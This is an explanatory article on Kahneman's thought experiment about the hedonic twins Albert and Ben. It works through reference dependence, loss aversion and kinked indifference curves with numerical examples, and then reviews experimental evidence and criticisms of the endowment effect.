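# Albert and Ben: Kahneman's example of reference points in riskless choice

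## What is the story of Albert and Ben?

Albert and Ben are two imaginary workers in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a 2011 book on the psychology of judgment and choice. They have the same tastes and find two jobs equally good. Each takes one of the jobs, and some time later neither will trade. Kahneman, a psychologist who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, used them to argue against a standard assumption in economic theory that how much a person likes a job depends only on its terms, not on what came before it. The example concerns riskless choice, which means choice between options whose outcomes are certain, although the story does include one coin toss.

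### The raise, the vacation and the offer to swap

Albert and Ben are what Kahneman calls "hedonic twins", people with identical tastes. They hold identical junior jobs, with little income and little leisure. Their firm offers two improved positions and lets them decide who gets which. Position A comes with a $10,000 raise, and position B comes with one extra day of paid vacation each month. Since neither man has a preference, they toss a coin. Albert gets the raise and Ben gets the leisure. After both have grown used to their new terms, the company tells them they may switch jobs if they wish.

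Kahneman predicts that both men will stay where they are. The story is a thought experiment, and he did not test the prediction on real people. Its odd details serve as experimental controls. If the two men had different tastes, Albert might stay simply because he cares more about money than Ben does. If they had picked their own positions, each might have chosen the job he liked better. Because their tastes are identical and a coin decided their positions, only the job each man has been doing can explain a difference between them.

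### The map without a "you are here"

The diagram Kahneman had in mind, which students meet in their first economics course, helps explain why an economist might expect something else. The vertical axis shows yearly income and the horizontal axis shows days of leisure, so every point is a possible job. An indifference curve joins all the combinations of two goods that a person finds equally good, and a diagram with several such curves is an indifference map. Curves further up and to the right join better jobs.

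Kahneman gives no starting salary, so suppose the twins begin on $40,000 with 10 days off. That job is near the bottom left corner of the graph. Position A, at $50,000 and 10 days, is directly above it, and position B, at $40,000 and 22 days, is directly to its right. The twins find A and B equally good, so one curve runs through both, above the curve through their old job.

The curve bows toward the corner of the graph. Kahneman explains this shape by diminishing marginal utility: the more leisure people have, the less they care about another day of it, and the same is true of income and another dollar. A twin would therefore give up much more pay for another vacation day near A, where he has plenty of money and few days off, than near B. If people were willing to sell vacation days at the same price regardless of their income and leisure, the curves would be parallel straight lines. From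 A to B, a twin gives up $10,000 for 12 more days, an average of about $833 a day.

Albert and Ben then receive an offer to swap. The standard theory assumes that preferences are stable over time, so if A and B were equally attractive on the day of the coin toss, they still are. Albert can move along the curve from A to B, giving up $10,000 for 12 days, and be exactly as well off as before. Ben can make the reverse trade and also be as well off as before. As Kahneman puts it, people who are indifferent between two points need no incentive to move "from one to the other, or back."

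Under the standard theory, the twins should need "little or no incentive to switch," in Kahneman's words. A twin who stays put when offered nothing doesn't contradict the theory, because an indifferent person may choose either option. But a $100 bonus for moving would break the tie, so both twins should accept it. If Albert turns down $100 and then $1,000, and Ben turns down the same sums for the opposite move, no single indifference curve through A and B describes them both.

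Kahneman objects that the map does not show the job a person has now. He writes that some version of the figure has appeared in every economics textbook of the last hundred years, and that few of the millions who have looked at it noticed the omission. He had raised the point nine years before the book, in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), his Nobel prize lecture in Stockholm. "It is puzzling to a psychologist," he said there, that these maps do not show the decision maker's current holdings. He explained that economists leave the holdings out because they assume, in their theory of the consumer, that holdings do not matter.

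In the 2003 version of *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, published in the *American Economic Review*, Kahneman also traced the economist Ronald Coase's theorem to the same assumption. The theorem holds roughly that when bargaining is free, a thing will end up with whoever values it most, no matter who had it first. That conclusion no longer follows if having a thing changes how much a person values it.

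Kahneman thinks the current position obviously matters in decisions about pay, though economists' indifference curves leave it out. His first example is that unions and employers bargain over concessions from the existing contract. He also cites research by Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller, who found that the lowest wage unemployed workers would accept averaged 90% of their old one and fell by less than a tenth over a year. I think the second example is weaker, if only because an old wage is also decent evidence of what the next employer will pay.

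### How Albert's choice changes

Kahneman calls the current position a reference point, meaning the position from which a person judges other positions as gains or losses. It is often, though not always, what the person has now. While Albert was in the old job, both offers improved on it, so he was choosing between two gains. Once he has settled into position A, the $10,000 is part of his ordinary salary. Staying brings him nothing new, and moving to B brings 12 days of vacation and a pay cut.

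| Who is choosing, and from where | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Either twin, from the old job | Gain $10,000 | Gain 12 days |
| Albert, once used to A | No change | Gain 12 days, lose $10,000 |
| Ben, once used to B | Gain $10,000, lose 12 days | No change |

The jobs in the two columns stay the same from row to row, and only their descriptions change. The descriptions would make no difference to the twins if a $10,000 loss weighed as much as a $10,000 gain. Kahneman holds that people give a difference more weight when they feel it as a loss than when they feel it as a gain, which he calls loss aversion. The book's simplest illustration is a coin toss that costs $100 on tails and pays $150 on heads. Most people dislike the bet, and many want about $200 on heads before they will take it.

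In his old job, Albert found a gain of 12 days off as attractive as a gain of $10,000. Now that he is in position A, switching would still gain him the 12 days, but he would lose the $10,000, and that loss is worse than the gain was good. The days no longer make up for the money, so Albert stays. Ben also stays, because he would have to give up what Kahneman calls his "now-precious leisure", and the raise that once looked like a fair equivalent no longer makes up for that loss.

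Kahneman takes two lessons from this. The first is reference dependence, which means that people's ranking of two options changes when their reference point changes. The second is loss aversion, which means that the disadvantages of a change loom larger than its advantages, so people favor the situation they are already in. With reference dependence alone, each man could come to long for whatever he lacked. Albert would then want rest, Ben would want money, and they would swap at the first opportunity. Loss aversion explains why their tastes shift toward what they already have instead.

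Kahneman also says that loss aversion strongly biases people toward their reference situation, and generally toward small changes over large ones. They may still choose to change, because the benefits of an opportunity can exceed even overweighted losses. This is consistent with his statement that prospect theory has both twins "definitely" preferring to stay. The twins start out indifferent between the two positions, so even a slight extra weight on losses decides the choice. The example therefore shows the direction of the bias but not its size. Albert might well have moved if position B had come with 40 extra days.

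### Where the twins come from

The idea grew out of prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles that Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people judge a gamble by its gains and losses from a reference point, and give more weight to losses. In earlier theory, going back to a 1738 essay by Daniel Bernoulli, people judged a gamble by the total wealth it might leave them with. Albert's dilemma applies prospect theory to a choice without uncertainty.

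As a graduate student in Rochester in the early 1970s, the economist Richard Thaler collected examples of behavior that his professors' theories could not explain. One of them involved Richard Rosett, a professor and wine lover who firmly believed in standard theory. Rosett would never pay more than $35 for a bottle of a certain quality, yet he was very reluctant to sell one for $100. If a bottle had a single value to him, he should have been willing either to buy or to sell at nearly every price in between. Thaler later got an early draft of prospect theory and saw that it could explain Rosett's behavior, because the theory treats selling a bottle as a loss and buying one as a gain.

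Thaler used the term "endowment effect" for people's tendency to ask more to give up a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Albert and Ben appear in chapter 27 of Kahneman's book, which is named after the effect and mostly covers experiments on it, the best known of which used coffee mugs. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser documented a closely related pattern, status quo bias, in which people choose an option more often when it is the current state. The twins' refusal is a case of status quo bias. The endowment effect would show up in a comparison between the price Ben would ask for his 12 days and what he would have paid for them in the old job.

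People do not feel this reluctance about everything they give up. They readily trade a $5 bill for five singles, and a shopkeeper does not experience selling shoes as a loss. Kahneman's explanation is that people hold such things for exchange, whereas they hold a good wine for use. He also counts leisure, and the standard of living that an income supports, as held for use. This distinction matters for Albert because he would be giving up money, the most obvious example of something held for exchange. His $10,000 still counts as a loss because he is now living on it.

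Before the 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the twins appeared, without names, in Kahneman and Tversky (1984), *Choices, Values, and Frames*, the text of an address from the summer of 1983. There, two "hedonically identical twins" find two environments equally attractive, and "force of circumstance" puts one of them in each. Once they have adopted their new states as reference points, both prefer to stay where they are. Kahneman and Tversky thought that this kind of adaptation gives people limited protection against regret and envy, because it makes the life they missed and other people's possessions less attractive. Penguin's edition of the 2011 book reprints the 1984 article as Appendix B.

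Just before introducing the twins, the article describes a small study that comes closer to evidence than their story does. Respondents imagined holding one of two jobs, each with a certain weekly salary and workplace temperature. The researchers then offered them the other job, which was better in one respect and worse in the other. Most respondents in each group did not want to switch. If the two groups, like the twins, had similar tastes overall, a majority of people cannot prefer each job to the other regardless of which one they hold. However, the jobs were hypothetical, and the article gives no percentages.

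In the 2011 book, the twins both start in the old job, with little income and little leisure. This improves on the 1984 version because both new positions are gains from that starting point, so the twins' indifference makes sense before either has anything to lose. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) sets out the formal theory behind the story, a model of consumer choice in which the indifference curves change shape around the reference point. Kahneman's endnotes cite that paper for what is missing from the textbook figure.

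## Why would loss aversion make both twins refuse the swap?

In their 1991 model, Tversky and Kahneman assume that a person ranks all possible jobs separately for each reference point, and they set conditions that limit how those rankings can differ. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, restated the conditions for any number of goods. The twins' case has only two goods, so applying the conditions to it takes a few lines.

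### One ranking for each reference point

A job is a pair x = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is yearly income and x₂ is days off. With the starting terms supposed earlier, the old job is O = (40,000, 10), and the two new positions are A = (50,000, 10) and B = (40,000, 22). x ≽ᵣ y means that a person whose reference point is r finds x at least as good as y, and x ≻ᵣ y means that the person strictly prefers x to y. Textbook consumer theory is the special case in which preferences do not depend on r.

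For any fixed reference point, a person's ranking of jobs follows the standard rules of consumer theory. The person can compare any two jobs. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. More of one good, with no less of the other, is always better. Albert's choices are therefore consistent as long as his reference point doesn't change, and anything odd in his behavior has to come from a change in it.

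Loss aversion is a condition on such changes. Suppose y offers more of some good than x does, and a person's reference level of that good rises from what x offers to something no higher than what y offers. Choosing x used to mean forgoing a gain. Now it means taking a loss, so the person leans more toward y than before. In symbols, let i be the good in question, so that yᵢ > xᵢ, and let s be a reference point that is higher than r in good i and equal to it in everything else:

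If xᵢ = rᵢ and yᵢ ≥ sᵢ, then y ≽ᵣ x implies y ≻ₛ x.

Albert's move from O to A fits this condition. His reference income rises from $40,000, which is what B pays, to $50,000, which is what A pays, while his reference vacation stays at 10 days. He found A and B equally good from O, so once A is his reference point, he must find it strictly better than B, and he refuses the swap. Ben's reference vacation rises from 10 days to 22 while his reference income stays at $40,000, so he finds B strictly better than A and also refuses. Neither refusal depends on the size of the raise or on any formula for value. The condition covers changes in the reference level of one good only, and each twin's change is of this kind because both started in the old job.

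### Diminishing sensitivity

Under diminishing sensitivity, a difference between two jobs counts for less the further both of them lie from the reference point. Take salaries of $60,000 and $70,000. A person used to $50,000 cares about the gap at least as much as a person used to $40,000, because both salaries are nearer. With salaries of $20,000 and $30,000, it is the person used to $40,000 who cares at least as much. Tversky and Kahneman state one condition for gains and one for losses. With x, y, r and s as before:

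If xᵢ ≥ sᵢ, the move from r to s weakly favors y.

If rᵢ ≥ yᵢ, the move from r to s weakly favors x.

A move "weakly favors" y if anyone who was indifferent beforehand now finds y at least as good, and anyone who preferred y still does.

Diminishing sensitivity is easy to confuse with the diminishing marginal utility that bends the textbook curve. Diminishing marginal utility depends on how much a person has, while diminishing sensitivity depends on how far that is from what the person is used to. They have similar effects for gains but opposite effects for losses. Suppose Albert's firm cuts his $50,000 salary by $1,000 at a time, too fast for him to adapt. Each cut would hurt more than the one before under diminishing marginal utility, because he is getting poorer, but the first would hurt most under diminishing sensitivity.

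Loss aversion is enough to make the twins refuse, even without diminishing sensitivity. Munro and Sugden compared the conditions with experimental findings on reference points and showed that the loss aversion condition alone implies status quo bias. Diminishing sensitivity, the condition on losses far from the reference point, explained none of the findings.

### A score for each job

So far the conditions imply that both twins refuse, but not how much extra pay would change their minds. That takes a formula, and the simplest one adds up gains and losses good by good:

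u(x, r) = Σᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

Each function vᵢ turns a change in good i into points, with vᵢ(0) = 0, and the person prefers the job with the higher total. Loss aversion here means that vᵢ(w) < −vᵢ(−w) for any gain w, so a loss takes away more points than an equal gain adds. Diminishing sensitivity means that vᵢ flattens as gains or losses grow, which makes it concave for gains and convex for losses. The 1991 paper does not set out this additive form explicitly, but Kahneman confirmed to Munro and Sugden that he and Tversky had started with it.

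In the special case of constant sensitivity, a person's ranking of jobs depends on whether each job offers a gain or a loss in income and leisure relative to the reference point, but not on its distance from that point. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, call each pattern of gains and losses, such as less income with more leisure, a gain-loss regime. A person may rank jobs differently in different regimes, but within a regime the exact reference point doesn't affect the ranking. If x and y are both in the same regime relative to r, and both in that regime relative to s, then x ≽ᵣ y exactly when x ≽ₛ y.

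Blow and Crawford proved that without constant sensitivity, an economist can fit a reference-dependent model to almost any record of a consumer's purchases, even if the reference points are known. The consumer's trade-offs can then differ at each reference point, so a choice from one barely limits choices from another.

Constant loss aversion is narrower still. A single number for each good, the loss aversion coefficient λᵢ, fixes how its losses compare with its gains. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give a linear version. With wᵢ for the points that one unit of good i is worth as a gain, it reads:

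vᵢ(z) = wᵢz if z ≥ 0, and vᵢ(z) = λᵢwᵢz if z < 0.

Tversky and Kahneman used λ for the inverse of this number, so a loss that counts double has a λ of 2 here and ½ in their paper.

### The twins in numbers

Suppose that the $10,000 raise and the 12 days of vacation are each worth 10 points as gains (an invented figure), that value is linear, and that λ is 2 for both goods. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) give a figure of about 2 for small and moderate sums of money in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*. They also diagram one choice as seen from four reference points. For the twins, the fourth would be a job with both the raise and the vacation, one of which the firm then takes away.

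| Reference point | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| O, the old job | 10 | 10 |
| A, Albert's position | 0 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| B, Ben's position | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 |
| A job with both | −20 | −20 |

The positions tie in both the top and bottom rows, but small differences between them matter more in the bottom row. If B paid $1,000 more, it would score 1 point higher than A when judged from the old job and 2 points higher when judged from the job with both.

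Albert would need an extra $5,000 a year to make up for the swap, and Ben would need an extra $10,000. With $5,000 added to B's salary, Albert would lose only $5,000 in pay, a loss of 10 points that the 12 days would just offset. Ben's pay already rises if he moves to A, so any extra money is a further gain, worth 1 point per $1,000. He needs 10 more points to offset the 20 he loses in leisure, and that takes $10,000. Under the standard theory, neither twin would need extra pay.

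Albert and Ben are equally attached to their jobs, since each scores the swap at −10. Albert would accept less money than Ben because the payment reduces his loss of pay, and losses count double. If the firm offered extra vacation instead of money, Albert would need 12 extra days and Ben only 6. Albert would accept $5,000 only if he subtracted it from his pay cut. If he thought of it as a separate bonus, he would also need $10,000.

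For other values of λ, Albert's price is $10,000 × (1 − 1/λ) and Ben's is $10,000 × (λ − 1). These prices are $909 and $1,000 at λ = 1.1, and $6,667 and $20,000 at λ = 3. Ben's price rises without limit as λ increases, but Albert's always stays below $10,000, because with a payment that large he would lose no pay and get the days for free.

Both twins refuse only if loss aversion applies to both goods. O'Donoghue and Sprenger let λ differ from good to good, and note that a person might feel gains and losses in mugs but not in money. If λ were 1 for income and 2 for leisure, Albert would score the swap at 10 − 10 = 0 and would move for a small bonus, while Ben would still want $10,000. The earlier doubt about whether people feel a pay cut as a loss therefore applies only to Albert.

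The 1991 model also includes only changes. Blow and Crawford point out that in most later models people care about levels too. Suppose the extra income and the extra days are each worth another 10 points, whatever the twin is used to. These points cancel out in the swap, so both men still refuse by a margin of 10 points. But every extra dollar now counts twice, once as income and once as a change, so the prices fall to $3,333 for Albert and $5,000 for Ben.

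### Kinked and crossing curves

With the same numbers, Albert's indifference curve has a kink at his current job, unlike the curves on the textbook map. To the right of his position, where he has more leisure, each added day gains him 10/12 of a point and each $1,000 he gives up loses him 2 points, so he would pay at most $417 for a day. To the left, each day he gives up loses him 20/12 of a point and each added $1,000 gains him only 1 point, so he would want at least $1,667 for a day. The slope therefore changes by a factor of 4 at the kink. Loss aversion for money accounts for one factor of 2 and loss aversion for leisure for the other, so the combined factor is λ × λ.

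The curve is asymmetric because, from the same starting point, Albert's price for gaining a vacation day differs from his price for giving one up. A smooth textbook curve also bends, but it has only one slope at any given point, so a textbook Albert who would pay up to $833 for one more day would also give one up for about $833. The loss-averse Albert neither buys nor sells a day at any price between $417 and $1,667.

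Albert's curve falls to $45,000 at 12 days to the right of A, which is $5,000 above B. Ben's curve rises to $60,000 at 12 days to the left of B, which is $10,000 above A. These gaps are the payments worked out above. Between A and B, the curves cross at 18 days off and a salary of $46,667, a job for which either man would be just willing to leave his own.

Students learn that indifference curves never cross. Kahneman and colleagues trace this rule to an unstated assumption that trades are reversible. Under this assumption, someone who owns x and is indifferent about trading it for y would also be indifferent about trading back once they owned y. Albert's preferences violate this assumption. From A, he is indifferent about moving to a job with $45,000 and 22 days. But if he got used to that job and was then offered A again, he would gain $5,000, worth 5 points, and lose 12 days, worth 20,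 so he would refuse by 15 points.

Each person's ranking from a single reference point is consistent, so indifference curves can cross only if they are drawn from different reference points. Jack Knetsch measured curves that crossed in this way for people who started with pens and people who started with money.

The map drawn from the old job also has kinks, but in different places. The curve is straight between A and B, at $833 a day. It is steeper to the left of A, where a twin would have fewer than his original 10 days, and flatter beyond B, where he would earn less than his original $40,000. O'Donoghue and Sprenger show the same three-part shape for gambles with two possible outcomes.

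### Limits of the additive form

Adding up the goods separately rules out complements, which are goods worth more together than apart. A job with both the raise and the vacation must score exactly 20 relative to the old job. A twin who likes to travel might score it 25, since days off are worth more with money to spend on them, and the additive form cannot represent his tastes. Blow and Crawford call this kind of separability "a non-starter" in standard demand analysis, but note that everyone who has applied reference-dependent models has kept it without testing it.

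The additive form also leaves out how similar two goods are. Munro and Sugden imagine a consumer who is reluctant to trade chocolate for cola but happily trades Cadbury chocolate for Nestlé, or Pepsi for Coke. If each brand is treated as a separate good, the additive form cannot produce this pattern, because losing a Cadbury bar subtracts the same number of points whatever replaces it.

If Albert counted only changes, he could trade away almost all of his salary. Suppose each extra day off is worth less to him than the last, so that at $400 a day he buys three and stops. Once he is used to 13 days and $48,800, three more days at the same price look as good as the first three did, and he buys again. Munro and Sugden point out that such a person repeats the trade until the good he is giving up runs out. After 41 rounds, Albert would have 133 days off and a salary of $800.

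The additive form with diminishing sensitivity also predicts an unusual curve shape for losses. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, report that Kahneman and Tversky's first attempts implied curves that bulge toward the reference point for both gains and losses. This is the textbook shape for gains but the reverse of it for losses. A twin who had both the raise and the vacation, and had to accept cuts, would rather lose only pay or only vacation days than some of each. Early experiments did not confirm the prediction, which surprised Kahneman and Tversky.

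The published conditions do not require the additive form, and Starmer and Sugden read them as an attempt to allow for complements while keeping the intuitions behind that form. The conditions retain diminishing sensitivity for losses, so they still allow the reversed curves and circular trades. Munro and Sugden suggested replacing the conditions on loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity with a single one. Under it, when two options trade one good off against another, raising the reference level of a good always favors the option with more of that good. Both twins still refuse under this condition. Munro and Sugden also found smooth curves that satisfy it, so the refusal does not require a kink. With smooth curves, the price Albert would accept for giving up an hour of leisure would be nearly the same as the price he would pay to gain one, and his reluctance would grow with the size of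 the swap.

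## Do real people refuse such swaps, and is loss aversion the reason?

To test Kahneman's thought experiment directly, researchers would randomly give workers either a raise or extra vacation and later let them switch. In most of the closest experiments, people answer questions about imaginary jobs or actually swap small items such as mugs and chocolate bars.

### Choosing between two new jobs

In a 1991 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked 106 people to imagine that their part-time training job was ending and that they had to choose between two new jobs. One offered limited contact with other people and a 20-minute commute. The other was moderately sociable but had a 60-minute commute. In one version of the question, the training job was lonely, with a 10-minute commute. In the other, it came with plenty of pleasant company and an 80-minute commute. Kahneman and colleagues report that 70% of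 respondents chose the job with the shorter commute in the first version, and 33% in the second.

The training job was over in both versions, so under the standard theory it should not have affected the choice. Loss aversion can explain why it did. People used to a 10-minute commute would lose time in either new job, so the 40-minute difference between the two mattered a lot to them. People used to good company would lose some of it in either job, and they cared more about the difference in company. Nobody could stay in the old job, so the result is hard to explain by a dislike of moving. But the jobs were hypothetical, and because staying was not an option, nobody could refuse a swap.

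The paper also describes a study in which students stood to win either a restaurant dinner or a professional photo portrait, and could trade it for a more generous version of either gift. Among those who traded, 81% of the dinner group chose the dinners, compared with 52% of the photo group. A student who started with a dinner lost nothing by trading for more dinners, but had to give up the dinner to get photographs. Even so, about half of the traders in the photo group gave up their photographs, so the starting gift influenced choices but didn't fully determine them.

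### Mugs for chocolate

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) describes the real swap most like the twins'. In a classroom, Knetsch gave 76 University of Victoria students a coffee mug and 87 others a large bar of Swiss chocolate. After they filled in a short questionnaire, he offered each group the other item. To trade, a student only had to hold up a piece of colored paper. A third group of 55 students chose between the two items, and 56% of them took the mug.

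If owning an item made no difference, about 44% of the mug owners and 56% of the chocolate owners would have preferred the other item, or roughly 82 of the 163 students. Only about 17 traded, while 89% of the mug owners and 90% of the chocolate owners kept what they had. Unlike the twins, many of the students who kept their item presumably preferred the other one.

Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, repeated the exercise with a representative panel of German households. Interviewers gave each respondent either a towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about €5, and offered to swap it for the other at the end of the interview. Because the items were assigned at random, about half of the roughly 2,800 respondents should have traded, but only 32% did. The reluctance was weaker than in Knetsch's classes, but it is clearly not limited to students. Respondents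 who traded were also slightly more likely to move home in the following year, by about 1.7 percentage points. The difference is small, but moving home is much closer in scale to changing jobs than swapping a towel is.

Knetsch obtained the crossing indifference curves mentioned earlier by giving one group five pens and another group $4.50. He then made each person a series of offers, such as a dollar for one of the pens, and drew a curve separating the offers they accepted from those they refused. The groups' average curves crossed because the pens were worth more money to people who had started with pens. The two average curves came from different people, but chance decided who got what, as it did for Albert and Ben.

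### How much owners want

Standard theory allows people to refuse an even swap, so prices are more informative than refusals. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided students into three groups. Sellers received a mug and marked whether they would sell it at each price on a list. Buyers marked whether they would buy one at each price. Choosers had no mug and marked, for each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of money. The researchers ran the experiment at two universities, the second time with price tags left on the mugs.

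The last two columns below show λ for mugs and for money, calculated from the median prices with the additive formula from the 1991 model. λ for mugs is the sellers' price divided by the choosers' price, and λ for money is the choosers' price divided by the buyers' price.

| Students | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers | λ for mugs | λ for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 at Simon Fraser | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 2.28 | 1.09 |
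| 117 at British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Sellers and choosers had the same options, to go home with either a mug or the money, but the median seller wanted at least twice as much money as the median chooser. Knetsch found a similar ratio with chocolate. Students who started with chocolate bars valued them at $1.83 each on average, while students who started with dollar bills valued the chocolate bars at $0.90.

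If the λ for mugs also applied to leisure, Ben would want about $12,800 to swap using the first set of figures, or $10,000 using the second. Albert's price depends on the λ for money, and would be about $800 or $4,300. The evidence for Ben's reluctance is therefore more consistent than the evidence for Albert's. These figures are only illustrative, because they compare medians from different groups of people, and spending $3 on a mug is not much like taking a pay cut. Kahneman and his coauthors also doubt that buyers feel ordinary spending as a loss.

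A telephone survey on fairness, which Kahneman and colleagues also report, is more relevant to Albert. When a company in a recession without inflation cut wages by 7%, 63% of respondents called it unfair. When inflation was 12% and the company raised pay by only 5%, 22% did. Purchasing power fell by about the same amount in both cases, but only the first company lowered the dollar amount workers were paid. People seem to treat a drop in salary as a loss, though judging an employer's conduct is different from deciding whether to accept a lower salary in return for days off.

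### Wealth and habit

A difference in wealth can sometimes explain why a seller asks more than a buyer offers, because the seller owns a mug and is therefore slightly richer. It cannot explain the gap between sellers and choosers, who had the same options, or the twins' refusal to swap. Albert has more money and Ben has more free time, but both choose between positions A and B, and under the standard theory only those final positions matter. Albert's higher salary should, if anything, make him more willing to give up a dollar, and the curve through A and B already accounts for that.

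Habit could play a larger part in the story, because the firm makes its offer only after both men have grown used to their terms. By then Ben may have taken up sailing and Albert may have a larger mortgage. Their tastes would no longer be identical, and each could prefer his own job without being loss averse.

The same problem affects a survey of California electricity customers, one of the few studies of people who had lived with their position for some time. Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo asked two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other, to rank six combinations of reliability and price. Like the twins, most people in each group preferred what they already had. In the more reliable group, 60.2% ranked their own combination first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's service at a 30% lower rate. In the less reliable group, 58.3% ranked their own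 combination first, and 5.8% wanted the better service at a 30% higher rate. But the service was not randomly assigned, and Kahneman and colleagues concede that people with frequent outages may have learned to cope with them, or discovered "that candlelight dinners are romantic."

In the laboratory, people have no time to form such habits. In experiments with more than 700 people, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found what they call an "instant endowment effect", because participants valued an object more highly as soon as they received it. Neither sentimental attachment nor practice in using a mug can plausibly develop in a few minutes. People can therefore refuse a swap without having formed a habit, though habits formed over a year in a job could easily make them more reluctant.

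Owners might also quickly come to like their possessions more. George Loewenstein and Kahneman tested this with 63 students, half of whom received a pen. When offered a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56% of the pen owners chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others. Yet the owners did not rate pens as more attractive. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that ownership mainly makes a thing more painful to give up, not more appealing. On that view, Ben could refuse the swap without liking leisure more than Albert does.

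One class of 63 is weak evidence for this, and later results suggest the opposite. *Owning leads to valuing* (Białek, Gao and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 samples totaling 3,024 participants and found that people valued things more when they owned them, by about 0.57 standard deviations. Greater liking may therefore explain part of the reluctance to trade.

### Inertia and bad terms

Someone asked to exchange a quarter for another quarter will probably keep the first one because there is no reason to act. The marketing researcher David Gal argued in 2006 that much of the evidence for loss aversion reflects such inertia, and he developed the criticism with Derek Rucker in 2018. According to *On Hreha on behavioral economics*, Gal and Rucker accept that people often behave as if they were loss averse, but attribute this to other biases, especially status quo bias and the endowment effect.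 Kahneman and Tversky treat those two patterns as consequences of loss aversion, so the dispute is partly about which explains the other.

Inertia explains a refusal well when the swap is even and the person is indifferent, as in the twins' case. It explains the prices in the mug study less well. Sellers had to mark an answer at every price, so keeping the mug took as much effort as selling it, and a small payment should have been enough to overcome inertia. The answers to the job question are also hard to explain by inertia, since everyone had to take a new job. For the twins, a bonus for switching would help distinguish the two explanations, because Albert should accept $100 if he is merely inert but might hold out for thousands if he is loss averse.

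Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick proposed in 2012 that people are reluctant to trade on bad terms. Suppose a mug costs $6 in the shop and is worth $3 to everyone in the room. Its owner may refuse to sell for $4 because that is below the shop price, while a buyer refuses to pay $4 because the mug is worth only $3 to them. Selling prices then exceed buying prices even though nobody is loss averse.

This could explain part of the gap for mugs, which have well-known prices, but it fits the direct swap less well. In Knetsch's experiment, the mug sold for $4.95 and the chocolate for around $6, so mug owners would have gained about a dollar by trading, yet 89% declined. The twins' swap also favors one side. It values a vacation day at $833, more than four times what either man earns for a day's work on the salaries supposed earlier. Albert might well think that too much to pay for a day off. But Ben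 would receive that amount for each day he gave up, and since those are good terms for him, a dislike of bad terms gives him no reason to refuse.

### Experience and replication

Traders may learn to overcome their reluctance to swap. In 2003 the economist John List gave collectors of sports cards and pins one of two pieces of memorabilia for completing a survey, then let them exchange it for the other. Research Live's *New frontiers* cites the experiment as evidence that experienced traders are less prone to the endowment effect. This finding is compatible with Kahneman's distinction between goods held for exchange and goods held for use, since a dealer has more practice at seeing a collectible as stock.

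But experience does not always remove people's reluctance to trade. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran four successive markets in which theory predicted 11 mug trades each time, and saw only 4, 1, 2 and 2. The same students had traded tokens with a fixed cash value almost exactly as theory predicts, so they understood the rules. Fehr and Kübler also point to a study of share offerings in India, where even experienced investors could be reluctant to trade shares they had been allocated by lottery. Few workers get much practice at trading salary for days off anyway.

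Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler raised a more serious doubt in 2005, when they changed the procedures, trained participants extensively and found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Endowment effect*. In a passage quoted in *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, they concluded that such gaps do not reflect a fundamental feature of people's preferences. But Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate this result and still found a gap. Its size appears to depend on circumstances. Ho and Nagler (2025), in *Does Altruism Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, found a smaller gap among people who had first given to charity.

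Newer replications of the mug study support the original finding. Kurt, Livingston and Young (2025), in *Using Bayes Factor Functions to synthesize evidence from replications of experiments*, repeated it in small classes at Bentley University, with mugs that cost $12.98. The results from the first five classes best supported an effect of about 0.61 standard deviations. They kept each class too small to be conclusive on its own because they wanted to study how to combine weak results. They planned five more classes, so the estimate is provisional, but together with the German panel's results, it makes an accident of the early experiments an unlikely explanation for the reluctance to trade.

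### Is loss aversion the cause?

The review *The Endowment Effect* (2013) acknowledged doubts about the effect's robustness but still called loss aversion the leading paradigm. The case for loss aversion has since weakened. If loss aversion causes people to ask too much for what they own, people who are more loss averse in gambles should show a larger endowment effect. Chapman, Dean and colleagues tested this with real payments in surveys of 4,000 American adults, reported in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023). Participants asked more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy it, but this gap was essentially unrelated to their loss aversion in gambles. Fehr and Kübler found a correlation of 0.01 between their respondents' trading and loss aversion.

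Because a person might be loss averse about towels but not about money, Chapman and colleagues used lottery tickets, so that both measures would concern money. They still found no link between the two. Some smaller studies have found one, including two with students and one with non-students in Germany. Chapman and colleagues did see hints of a link among participants who scored in the top 5–10% on a measure of intelligence, which may explain some of the disagreement.

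The size of the gap is also hard to explain by loss aversion. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) cites an earlier survey of studies in which selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices. With a λ of 2 for both the good and money, the additive formula gives a ratio of only 4. Kahneman and colleagues accepted in 1991 that ordinary loss aversion cannot account for the largest gaps. These often involve health risks or the environment, where people may feel responsible for harm or see payment as a bribe.

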